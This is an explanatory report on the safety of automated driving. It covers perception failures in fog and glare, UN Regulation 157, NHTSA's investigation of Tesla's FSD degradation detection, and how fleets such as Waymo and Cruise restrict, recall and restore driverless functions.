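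Fog limits the driver's view as well as the camera's. If the radar still detects vehicles at 150 metres, a driver who takes over may have less information than the system did. The system should therefore slow the vehicle before or during the takeover request, so that the driver starts at a speed suited to the visibility. Late warnings about poor visibility are also an issue in the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system.

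### When perception fails faster than a person can respond

Mud can cover a camera in a fraction of a second, and low sun can blind it as soon as the car leaves a tunnel. At 100 km/h, a car reaches a stationary vehicle that becomes visible in fog 50 metres ahead in 1.8 seconds, so a driver who needs five seconds to take over cannot prevent the collision.

If the car lost all perception, it could only predict where other vehicles would be from their last known positions. These predictions become unreliable after about two to three seconds because other drivers may brake or change lanes. Stopping from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes nine seconds, so even if the car braked immediately, it would have no reliable information about traffic for most of the stop. A level 3 car therefore needs to be fail-operational, which means that it keeps enough perception to continue driving after any single failure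 instead of just switching off safely.

Several sensors can provide such a reserve. If one camera of a stereo pair fails, the other can still detect lane markings and classify objects, while radar or lidar measures distances. This works only if the cameras have separate power supplies and processors. Under Regulation 157, the failure of a single sensor doesn't normally count as severe, so the system must still be able to keep driving during the takeover request after losing one.

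A second camera helps little in conditions that impair both cameras, such as fog or spray. The car then needs a different kind of sensor, a lower speed before it enters the fog, or both. The regulation also states that a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event, even if the malfunction occurs without a component failure. This requirement covers the functional insufficiencies described at the beginning, but the manufacturer has to propose how to meet it and convince the testers that the approach is safe.

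### What Regulation 157 checks and records

The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the original regulation, which entered into force in January 2021 and limited the systems to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h also added rules on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. Above 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it doesn't always have to stop in a fast-moving lane.

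The driver can activate the system only if the weather and road are suitable, no relevant failure is present, the data recorder works and the system has passed a self-check. If one of these conditions is no longer met, the system must normally issue a takeover request immediately. The self-check could confirm, for example, that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range since the start of the trip. A badly degraded sensor would fail this check. But one detection doesn't show how many other objects the system missed, and the range may have fallen since.

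The United Nations text mentions three possible strategies for poor visibility: preventing activation, returning control to the driver and reducing speed. The manufacturer chooses and describes its strategy, and the testers assess it. This allows for different sensors, but two approved cars could respond quite differently to the same fog bank.

The system continues to operate after an emergency manoeuvre, which includes any braking harder than 5 m/s². That makes sense when another driver has cut in. But if the car braked hard because it detected a stationary vehicle too late, the same thing could happen again a minute later. The manufacturer should therefore have the system check the cause and lower its maximum speed if late detection may be to blame.

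The required data recorder is meant to establish whether the human or the system was driving. It stores each takeover request with the date, the time and a reason, but the reason "unplanned event" includes bad weather, roadworks, missing lane markings and lost cargo, so the record alone doesn't show that fog caused the request. To learn from takeover requests, the manufacturer also has to store the estimated detection range, the monitor's signal and the mode the system selected.

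Other rules apply to vehicles that have no driver to take over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The global rules adopted in June 2026 should enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers must then provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. For a driverless vehicle, this evidence will depend heavily on how well the vehicle can stop by itself.

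### Planning around an uncertain object

A planner can also respond to uncertainty about one object without changing the vehicle's mode. Peng and colleagues tested this with a street cleaner whose striped uniform made him look like a traffic cone when he bent down. Treating him as a cone is dangerous because he may step into the car's path.

Their system combines five detectors and calculates an entropy from the average probability *p_c* for each object class *c*:

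*E* = −Σ [*p_c* ln *p_c* + (1 − *p_c*) ln(1 − *p_c*)]

The value is zero when all the probabilities are 0 or 1, and it rises as they approach one half. If the average is 0.5 for a person, 0.5 for a cone and zero for everything else, *E* is 1.39. The system adds 10% for each detector that misses the object. If only two of the five detect it, the result is 1.39 × 1.3 = 1.80. Values above 1.2 count as medium uncertainty and values above 1.6 as high.

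The planner tries to avoid a zone around each object, which is longer and wider for a person than for a cone. At medium uncertainty, it treats every object as a person. At high uncertainty, it also makes the person's zone 8 metres longer and 1 metre wider. The researchers fed detection results from real videos into a simulation in which a car approached the cleaner at 54 km/h, and ran the vehicle model on separate real-time hardware. They compared the planner with one that used only the object class.

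| Detected as | Uncertainty | Planner using only the class | Planner using uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, then cone | High | Starts to move aside, then returns to the lane centre | Passes with a safe distance |
| Cone, then person | High | Drives straight past | Passes with a safe distance |
| Person | High | Passes with a safe distance | Moves aside earlier and further |
| Person | Low | Passes with a safe distance | Behaves much the same |

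The results show that using uncertainty can correct a dangerous classification without making the car more cautious when perception is certain. However, all four cases involve the same scene, and the planner can leave more space only around objects that at least one detector has found. In a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult images, the false-alarm rate for high uncertainty was 10.8%. If that rate also applied in ordinary traffic, the planner would be adding about one unnecessary safety margin at any time on a street with ten objects, and it might find no path through a narrow street. Peng and colleagues had not yet tested the complete system on the road.

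### Operating limits that change with field data

The speed formula treats the detection range as known, but engineers have to estimate it from a limited number of encounters. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022) includes this uncertainty in the speed limit. The method estimates how often a dangerous situation occurs and how often perception fails in it, then uses statistical confidence limits to find the highest speed at which the safety claim still holds. As field data accumulate, the estimates become more precise and the permitted speed can rise. The paper demonstrates the method with an example, not with a fleet on the road.

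A simple example shows how much data this can take. Suppose a car encounters a stationary obstacle in its lane once every 1,000 hours, and the safety claim allows one crash with such an obstacle in 10 million hours. Perception may then detect the obstacle too late in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need 30,000 encounters without a late detection to support this claim with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would collect them in 300 days.

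The required detection distance depends on the speed. If the fleet detected every obstacle by the time it was 80 metres away, but had not yet detected several at 181 metres, the data would support driving at 84 km/h but not at 130 km/h. Driving slowly still produces evidence about higher speeds, because engineers can use the recordings to find the distance at which the system first detected each obstacle. The manufacturer can therefore start with a low speed limit and raise it without first exposing customers to the higher speed.

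Collecting enough data on rare conditions remains a problem. If fog accounts for 2% of driving, the fleet would need 41 years to collect 30,000 encounters in it. Engineers also need another way to find obstacles that the car passes without ever detecting, or the estimate will be too optimistic. After a major software update, they may have to lower the speed limit again until they have evidence about the new version, and customers may find this hard to accept.

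### Questions for developers

*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) contains 155 questions for developers of level 3 and 4 cars, mainly for motorways and parking. The code comes from L3Pilot, an EU-funded project in which carmakers, suppliers and research institutes tested 70 vehicles in seven countries. It does not prescribe technical solutions. Developers may answer "no" to a question, but the code strongly recommends that they record the reason if they don't address it.

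The first five questions concern the minimal risk manoeuvre. They ask whether:

- the function has a fallback if the driver ignores a takeover request;
- developers have defined when the manoeuvre starts and ends, and what final state it should reach in different situations;
- the sensors can support it in all conditions within the operational design domain (ODD), including after a fault;
- the finished function has been tested in different traffic and weather, including the reactions of other road users;
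- the vehicle actually reaches a safe state afterwards, including after production has started.

For perception, the question about sensors matters most. Cao and colleagues point out that the manoeuvre begins when the function has reached its limits, so some of the usual information will probably be missing. They advise developers to compare the information the manoeuvre needs with what the sensors can still supply, and to keep any gap as small as possible, for instance through redundancy. In the fog bank, a plan to stop on the hard shoulder would fail this comparison if the camera could no longer detect the edge of the road.

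The code also says that a level 3 function could have a very simple minimal risk manoeuvre, because the driver is supposed to be able to take over. But it recommends planning for a driver who doesn't respond, because of product liability. Given the takeover times above, safety is an equally strong reason. The questions can expose a missing plan, but they set no minimum detection range or acceptable failure rate. A manufacturer could answer "yes" to all five and still have a car that stops in the wrong place. To find out, it would have to record where its cars stop and what happens behind them.

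## The US investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed using only cameras, while a driver supervises. Its degradation detection system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust prevents the cameras from seeing well enough, and to warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating since October 2024 whether the system does this in time. The agency publishes the main documents from the investigation, which give outsiders some evidence of how such a system performs in customers' cars.

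### What the detector has to do

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a letter to NHTSA, describes FSD as a level 2 driver assistance system. The driver should be ready to brake at any moment, so FSD doesn't have to allow ten seconds for a handover, as a level 3 system does, but it still has to warn the driver early enough to brake in time. Suppose a car at 100 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle that its cameras can't see. If the driver reacts to the alert in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs 119 metres to stop. The alert must come at least 4.3 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at its original speed.

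A supervising driver needs the warning because they can see fog but not how well the cameras are working. With the sun visor down, the road may look clear to the driver while low sun blinds the front camera. NHTSA writes in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that drivers in the crashes under investigation may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

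### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 in response to four crashes that Tesla had reported under the Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), all four cars had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and broadly examined whether FSD responded appropriately to reduced visibility.

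NHTSA sent Tesla its first list of questions on 5 November, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Tesla asked the agency to keep its submissions confidential, saying competitors could use details of its software, data collection and planned changes. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one later response has no public version. Outsiders therefore know Tesla's technical answers mostly through NHTSA's summaries.

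NHTSA kept looking for similar cases. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows that on 2 December 2025 the agency asked for data on 22 reported incidents. On 3 March 2026 it asked for data on eight incidents, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). The two lists may overlap, and NHTSA has not published its conclusions about each incident.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The number of vehicles had grown largely because the case now included the 2025 and 2026 model years. The agency now described the problem more narrowly, as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. It also planned to analyse six more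 recent incidents that might be related.

An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). On 2 July, the agency sent Tesla 24 further questions, due on 12 August. Tesla faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about false alarms. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the latest available account, was published after a crash on 13 October. It still describes the case as an engineering analysis and reports no recall or closure.

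### What NHTSA says about the crashes

NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla and of the other seven from Standing General Order reports or the media. The nine crashes killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA did not say how many crashes involved each failure. The fixes differ, since a system that never recognises a condition such as glare needs better detection, while one that recognises it early but alerts the driver late needs a different rule for alerts.

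Tesla's responses also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either didn't detect the degraded state or alerted the driver too late for them to react. In each of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't give their number or make clear whether they are all among the nine, so the nine may include crashes without this failure. In the additional crashes, perception and its monitor failed together, which can easily happen when both depend on the same cameras.

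These findings are preliminary and based on the data NHTSA had in March 2026. The safety defect is still only an allegation, and the July letter uses the term "alleged defect". The agency also has not established that an earlier alert would have prevented any particular crash, which would depend on the vehicle's speed, the distance remaining and what the driver was doing.

### The update and the quieter alert

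Tesla introduced the detector in mid-2021, when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. On 27 June 2024, it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023, and the next day it started to develop an update. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA does not say so.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of them had it been installed. An earlier alert could count as an effect even if the car still crashed, so the update might have prevented fewer than three. According to Tesla's analysis, it would probably have made no difference in the other six. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update might have affected could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 70%.

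NHTSA's concern covers both the detector Tesla originally deployed and the updated version. In March 2026, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crash rates before and after.

NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), cites Tesla's April 2025 claim that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. The term suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image. If so, it could recover contrast that image processing throws away. A solution for glare would not necessarily work in fog or dust, because the software could not recover light scattered before it reached the camera.

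Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update turned it from red to yellow and removed its chime, so drivers who are watching the road have to glance at the screen to notice it. Tesla's reasons are not public. It may have wanted to annoy drivers less, since a monitor for rare failures produces mostly false alarms and people learn to ignore a chime that is usually wrong. But a silent alert is also easier to miss when the failure is real. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the change. It has not said which version of the alert, if any, the drivers in the nine crashes received.

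A warning also depends on the driver's attention. Digital Trends reports that Tesla checks this mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to the owner's manual, the check doesn't work if sunglasses hide the eyes. Low sun can therefore impair the front camera and also stop the attention check from working, if the driver puts on sunglasses that hide the eyes.

### Crashes that may be missing

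Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period under investigation. It has not estimated how many crashes are missing, or shown that Tesla deliberately withheld any.

In its July letter, NHTSA counts visibility as poor if the detector reported it, Tesla identified it after the crash, or a customer alleged it. A search based only on the detector's output would miss crashes in which the detector failed to recognise the poor visibility. The letter includes every crash in which FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the system switched off or the driver took over just before the crash.

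NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit of late crash reports from Tesla, which the company blamed on a data collection problem it said it had fixed. The audit concerns the timing and completeness of the reports, and nothing published so far links the data collection problem to the labelling limits.

### What the July questions could reveal

Several of the 24 questions ask for the measurements an engineer would want when assessing a monitor.

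| NHTSA asks for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms | How often the detector fails in Tesla's test data |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data | Whether Tesla prepared the detector for these conditions |
| Time from first visible obscurity to recognition, and from recognition to alert | Whether a delay arises in the detector or in the warning |
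| Alerts before each crash, including those the driver could not see | Whether the system recognised a problem without telling the driver |
| Detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the car could stop within the range of its cameras |
| Monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024 | How much driving the crashes should be compared with |

The error counts alone would not show whether the detector warns the driver in time. If it recognises fog one second before impact, its alarm may count as correct in a test, although the driver can no longer stop.

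NHTSA also asks about changes that Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Raising an alarm threshold makes the drive smoother but usually increases misses, and NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any such trade-off. Tesla received the extension for this question because it said it needed more time to compile the supporting studies.

The agency also wants Tesla to comment on 15 public statements. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post with a video about FSD's reported difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether each statement implies more capability than the system has, but has not ruled that any does. Drivers who believed the statements would have less reason to take over in fog before an alert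 appeared.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar or lidar

Musk argues for using cameras alone on the grounds that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information. In messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that safety would be higher with "pure vision" than with vision and radar. The argument has some technical merit, since radar echoes from bridges and manhole covers can cause needless braking. Musk conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. Electrek disputes this, saying such radar has been widely available for years.

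InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* reports that some Tesla engineers had objected to removing radar. According to Electrek, they warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

Tesla also points to its overall crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes with an airbag deployment when FSD is engaged, and about 2.1 million miles when Teslas are driven manually with active safety features. FSD's crash rate is therefore 2.4 to 2.7 times lower. These figures combine all kinds of weather, so FSD could have a good average record even if its detector performs badly in glare. They also measure FSD and its supervising driver together, so they leave out FSD errors that the driver corrected in time. Drivers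 may also switch FSD off when fog sets in, which would move some of the most difficult miles into the manual total.

Radar would help most in fog and dust, which it penetrates far better than cameras or lidar. Lidar works better than cameras in low sun because it supplies its own light. Either sensor could help the monitor even if Tesla did not use it to steer. For example, if FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead that radar still detected, the monitor could raise an alarm. This argument is based on physics, though, and NHTSA has not claimed that radar or lidar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

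Tesla submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has asked for the messages, tests and technical records behind it. According to Electrek, the document almost certainly shows that radar catches situations that cameras miss, and it could prove Tesla knew of a safety gap. The contents are not public, so Electrek is inferring this from the title, which could also refer to a single test or to a proposal that Tesla later rejected.

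A fair comparison would test cars with and without radar, using the same software on the same roads. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation in poor visibility from before and after it removed radar in 2021. But if Tesla also changed the cameras' software at that time, a difference between the two periods would not show the effect of removing radar.

### Why nine crashes do not give a miss rate

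NHTSA selected these nine cases because a crash had happened. The selection leaves out events where the detector warned the driver in time and the driver slowed down, as well as events where it missed a patch of fog on an empty road and no crash followed. The cases therefore show that the detector can fail in common conditions, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

The expected number of recorded crashes after a missed or late warning is

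*N* · *m* · *h* · *r*

where *N* is the number of times the cars met conditions that called for a warning, *m* is the share in which the warning was missing or late, *h* is the share of those that ended in a crash, and *r* is the share of those crashes that reached NHTSA's list. Suppose *N* is 10 million and half the crashes reached the list. If 1 in 10,000 failed warnings leads to a crash, nine recorded crashes imply a miss rate of 1.8%. If 1 in 100,000 does, the miss rate is 18%, and at 1 in 500,000 it is 90%. All these inputs are invented, but the nine crashes alone can't rule out any of the three results.

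Comparing the nine cases with other Tesla crashes doesn't help much. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026 alone, four of them fatal. That total includes Autopilot, Tesla's other driver assistance system, and covers all visibility conditions. The nine cases may be few because such crashes are rare, because reports are missing, or because NHTSA counted only cases with enough evidence.

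To estimate the miss rate, Tesla or an independent tester would need a random sample of drives through glare, fog and dust, including drives that ended safely. They would also need independent labels for visibility on those drives and a record of when the detector warned the driver. The mileage and error counts that NHTSA has requested would help only if Tesla's test data include enough conditions that the detector failed to recognise.

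## Deciding for a whole fleet when to restrict, suspend or restore a function

Nine crashes are too few to show how often Tesla's degradation detection fails, but the software keeps running in every car that has it until someone restricts or suspends it. Decisions about a fleet take days or months rather than seconds. Because the cars share software, a single restriction can remove a hazard from thousands of vehicles, but it can also needlessly stop thousands that were driving safely.

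### From a signal to a restored function

A fleet decision starts with a signal, such as a crash, a complaint or an unusual count in the field data. Staff then triage it, judging how serious the event is and whether it could soon happen again. They look for the cause and work out which other vehicles are exposed. In the meantime they restrict the function, which they often have to do before anyone knows the cause. They then repair the function, gather evidence that the repair works, and restore it.

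Waymo went through all these steps after its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes in spring 2026. The company reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

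On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. The engineers found that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would correct only the failure to recognise a zone, so a manufacturer that stops looking after finding one cause may leave another uncorrected.

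The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. A software defect is in every car that runs the affected version, whereas a manufacturing fault such as a badly made brake hose is in only some of the cars. The risk still depends on where a car drives. Waymo could keep its street service running because a car that stays on city streets never encounters a closed freeway lane.

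On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. The software update, which reached the first cars on 16 June, recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction. The filing describes what the update changed but gives no test results or accepted error rate, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence for restoration was.

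### What each instrument can do

| Instrument | Time to take effect | Works well for | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding places or weather | Hours | Hazards that maps or forecasts can locate | Misses hazards that appear without warning |
| Speed cap | Hours | Late detection | No help if the car never detects the object |
| Software rollback | Days | Errors that the latest version introduced | Brings back errors that the version had fixed |
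| Recall with new software | Weeks to months | Causes that engineers understand | The repair may fail or add new errors |
| Restricted permit | On the date of the order | One dangerous kind of driving | Ends at the border of the authority's territory |
| Suspended permit | On the date of the order | Failures that affect all driving, or loss of trust | Also stops driving that was safe |

Lowering the top speed from 100 to 70 km/h halves the braking distance. But on a freeway, a car travelling much more slowly than the surrounding traffic becomes a hazard itself.

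In the United States, a recall is a legal procedure in which the manufacturer declares a safety defect and provides a free remedy. The cars do not have to leave the road or visit a workshop. Waymo had already updated all 3,067 affected cars when it decided on its school bus recall in December 2025, but its flood recall of May 2026 began without a final repair. The public can therefore learn little from the word "recall" about whether the danger is over.

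Waymo owns its cars and can change where they drive on the same day it decides to. A manufacturer that sells its cars to customers has less control, because some cars are offline and some owners postpone updates. All the owners have also paid for the function that the manufacturer wants to restrict.

### One event or enough events

A manufacturer should decide before release how many events are too many and what action it will take at that threshold. If it waits until events have happened to set the threshold, it can always find a reason to wait for one more.

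Suppose the safety case claims that the fleet enters a closed lane once a month on average. A software update may have raised the true rate to four a month, and 5% of these entries injure someone. The table compares four rules for the first month after the update, using the Poisson distribution from the section on fleet data.

| Restrict after | Chance of restricting if the claim is true | Chance of restricting if the rate is four a month | Chance that the events counted have injured someone |
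|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 63% | 98% | 5% |
| 2 events | 26% | 91% | 10% |
| 3 events | 8% | 76% | 14% |
| 4 events | 2% | 57% | 19% |

Waiting for four events matches the usual standard of statistical significance, since a fleet that met its claim would reach that count less than 5% of the time. But the rule would miss the fourfold increase in 43% of cases, and by the time it applied, the chance of an injury would be almost one in five. Acting on the first event avoids most of that harm, but a fleet performing exactly as claimed would also trigger a restriction about once a month. If each restriction lasted a week, freeway service would be unavailable about a fifth of the time.

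Whether to restrict a function across the fleet depends on how severe the event could be and how much the restriction would disrupt service. One car driving among road workers at freeway speed is enough to justify restricting that kind of driving immediately. The manufacturer can lift the restriction within days if it finds an innocent explanation. One unnecessary slowdown on an empty road would not justify such a step. A sensible rule would impose a limited restriction after one severe event and a wider one after several.

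The calculation assumes that events occur independently. If one confusing closure misled all seven cars on 18 May, the seven events are strong evidence that the software fails at that type of closure, but only one observation of how often such closures occur. Engineers should therefore count closures as well as cars. They should also allow for the number of indicators they watch. If each of 50 indicators has a 2% monthly chance of a false alarm, they will produce about one false alarm a month on average.

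Restoring a function also requires a threshold. Suppose that before the repair, the cars entered one in 500 of the freeway closures they met. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,500 closures without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below that level. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 15,000. If the fleet met 100 closures a day, the first test would take 15 days and the second 150. But a restricted fleet doesn't drive on freeways without a human driver, so the evidence has to come from supervised drives, closed tracks and simulation.

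The total number of encounters can't replace such a count. In May, Waymo said its vehicles passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That number includes city streets, where speeds are lower and closures look different, so it is of little use for judging performance on freeways.

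### Which duties are in force

The main rules and standards had the following status at the end of November 2026.

| Text | Main duty after release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation on automated driving systems | Monitor safety in service and report to the authority | Not in force, objections possible until 30 January 2027 |
| European Union rules for fully automated vehicles | Manage safety over the system's lifetime | In force |
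| US Standing General Order | Report certain crashes | In force |
| US recall law | Report and remedy safety defects | In force |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Supervision of authorised vehicles in use | Passed, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitor AI systems in the field | Published in 2024, voluntary |

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the new Regulation at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty parties of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted by the parties unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it would enter into force on the day of that adoption.

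The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that are outside the type approval treaty, such as the United States. These countries still have to write it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the American delegate planned to publish the draft for public comment, and that China was preparing a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

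The UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting than on tests with fixed pass marks, as the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained in a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. Much therefore depends on what counts as reportable. Draft guidance of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, contains reporting templates and defines thresholds for critical occurrences, but creates no new obligations. SAE International proposed wording under which a performance issue is an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is. This would protect manufacturers from overreaction to a harmless deviation, but it could delay action on a new hazard whose frequency is not yet known. The drafting group has listed thresholds and the practical side of in-service monitoring as future work.

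The European Union already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime and to operate a safety management system.

American crash reporting is quicker but narrower. Under the version of the Standing General Order that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a driverless vehicle's crash within five days if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or deployed an airbag. Companies report less serious crashes monthly. The order does not cover a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Recall law covers defects that have not caused a crash, but the manufacturer largely decides for itself whether a defect affects safety, and it normally has five working days after that decision to notify NHTSA.

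Britain's Act sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver, a choice the Law Commissions had left to ministers. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and allows it to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers plan field monitoring before release. They then collect data from vehicles in service, compare the data with the assumptions in the safety argument, assess any new risk and respond. These steps, together with the re-approval of modified AI systems that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, cover the whole process from the first sign of a problem to restoring the function. However, the specification leaves each manufacturer to set the numerical thresholds that trigger a response.

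### Two proposals for monitoring

Perren and colleagues at the British laboratory TRL developed an 11-step framework for the UK government in 2022. Under this framework, the regulator sets minimum monitoring requirements before approval, and the manufacturer adds any that its own safety case needs. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, and the operator writes a separate safety case for each deployment. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer detects and investigates events, reporting severe ones immediately and the rest periodically. The regulator can then impose sanctions or, if the vehicle met the rules but was still unsafe, change the rules.

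The most useful part is the definition of an urgent event, which covers collisions with injuries and any event showing that the safety case no longer holds. A driverless car in a closed lane would therefore call for an immediate report even if it hit nothing. TRL also suggests comparing automated fleets with professional drivers, whose employers already record collisions and near misses under British fleet schemes. TRL designed the framework for shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph, and robotaxis on freeways would produce far more data and leave less time to react.

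An inspector can check a vehicle's brakes once a year, but its software may change several times between visits. To address this gap, the EU-funded research project CERTAIN has specified requirements for a system that monitors vehicles continuously with operational data. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes in-use safety assessment as still conceptual. In April the project was still preparing its report on governance, and it had not yet settled who should act on the evidence collected.

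### Cruise in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, and dragged her about six metres, making her injuries worse.

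California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars in November. In 2024 it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

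A single event was enough here because it was severe and the authority no longer trusted the company's information. A software update could correct the manoeuvre but could not restore that trust. Cruise had put cars with safety drivers back on the road before General Motors ended its robotaxi business in December 2024, but it never regained its driverless service in California, so the suspension was never lifted on evidence of a repair.

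### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

| Problem | First known event | First restriction or repair | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Update from 5 November, after 44 days | Decided 2 December |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Restriction the same day | Decided 24 April |
| Freeway construction, spring | 11 April 2026 | Restriction on 20 April, after 9 days | Decided 8 June |
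| Officers directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | Update from mid-September, after about 130 days | Filed 19 November |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | October 2026 | Suspension on 11 November, after up to 41 days | Filed 19 November |

The school bus problem came from software released in August 2025. Waymo's cars had long been programmed to stay out of the way of buses. The update changed how they predicted the behaviour of others, and some cars stopped for a school bus, decided they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Field monitoring picked up the first known case, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In October, engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. The filing mentions no interim restriction, such as avoiding school bus routes at the start and end of the school day, and no rollback,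 though the fault had appeared with a single release. Police had issued 12 citations by mid-November.

Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The human rate helps put the risk in proportion, but it is a poor reason to leave a known, correctable fault in thousands of cars.

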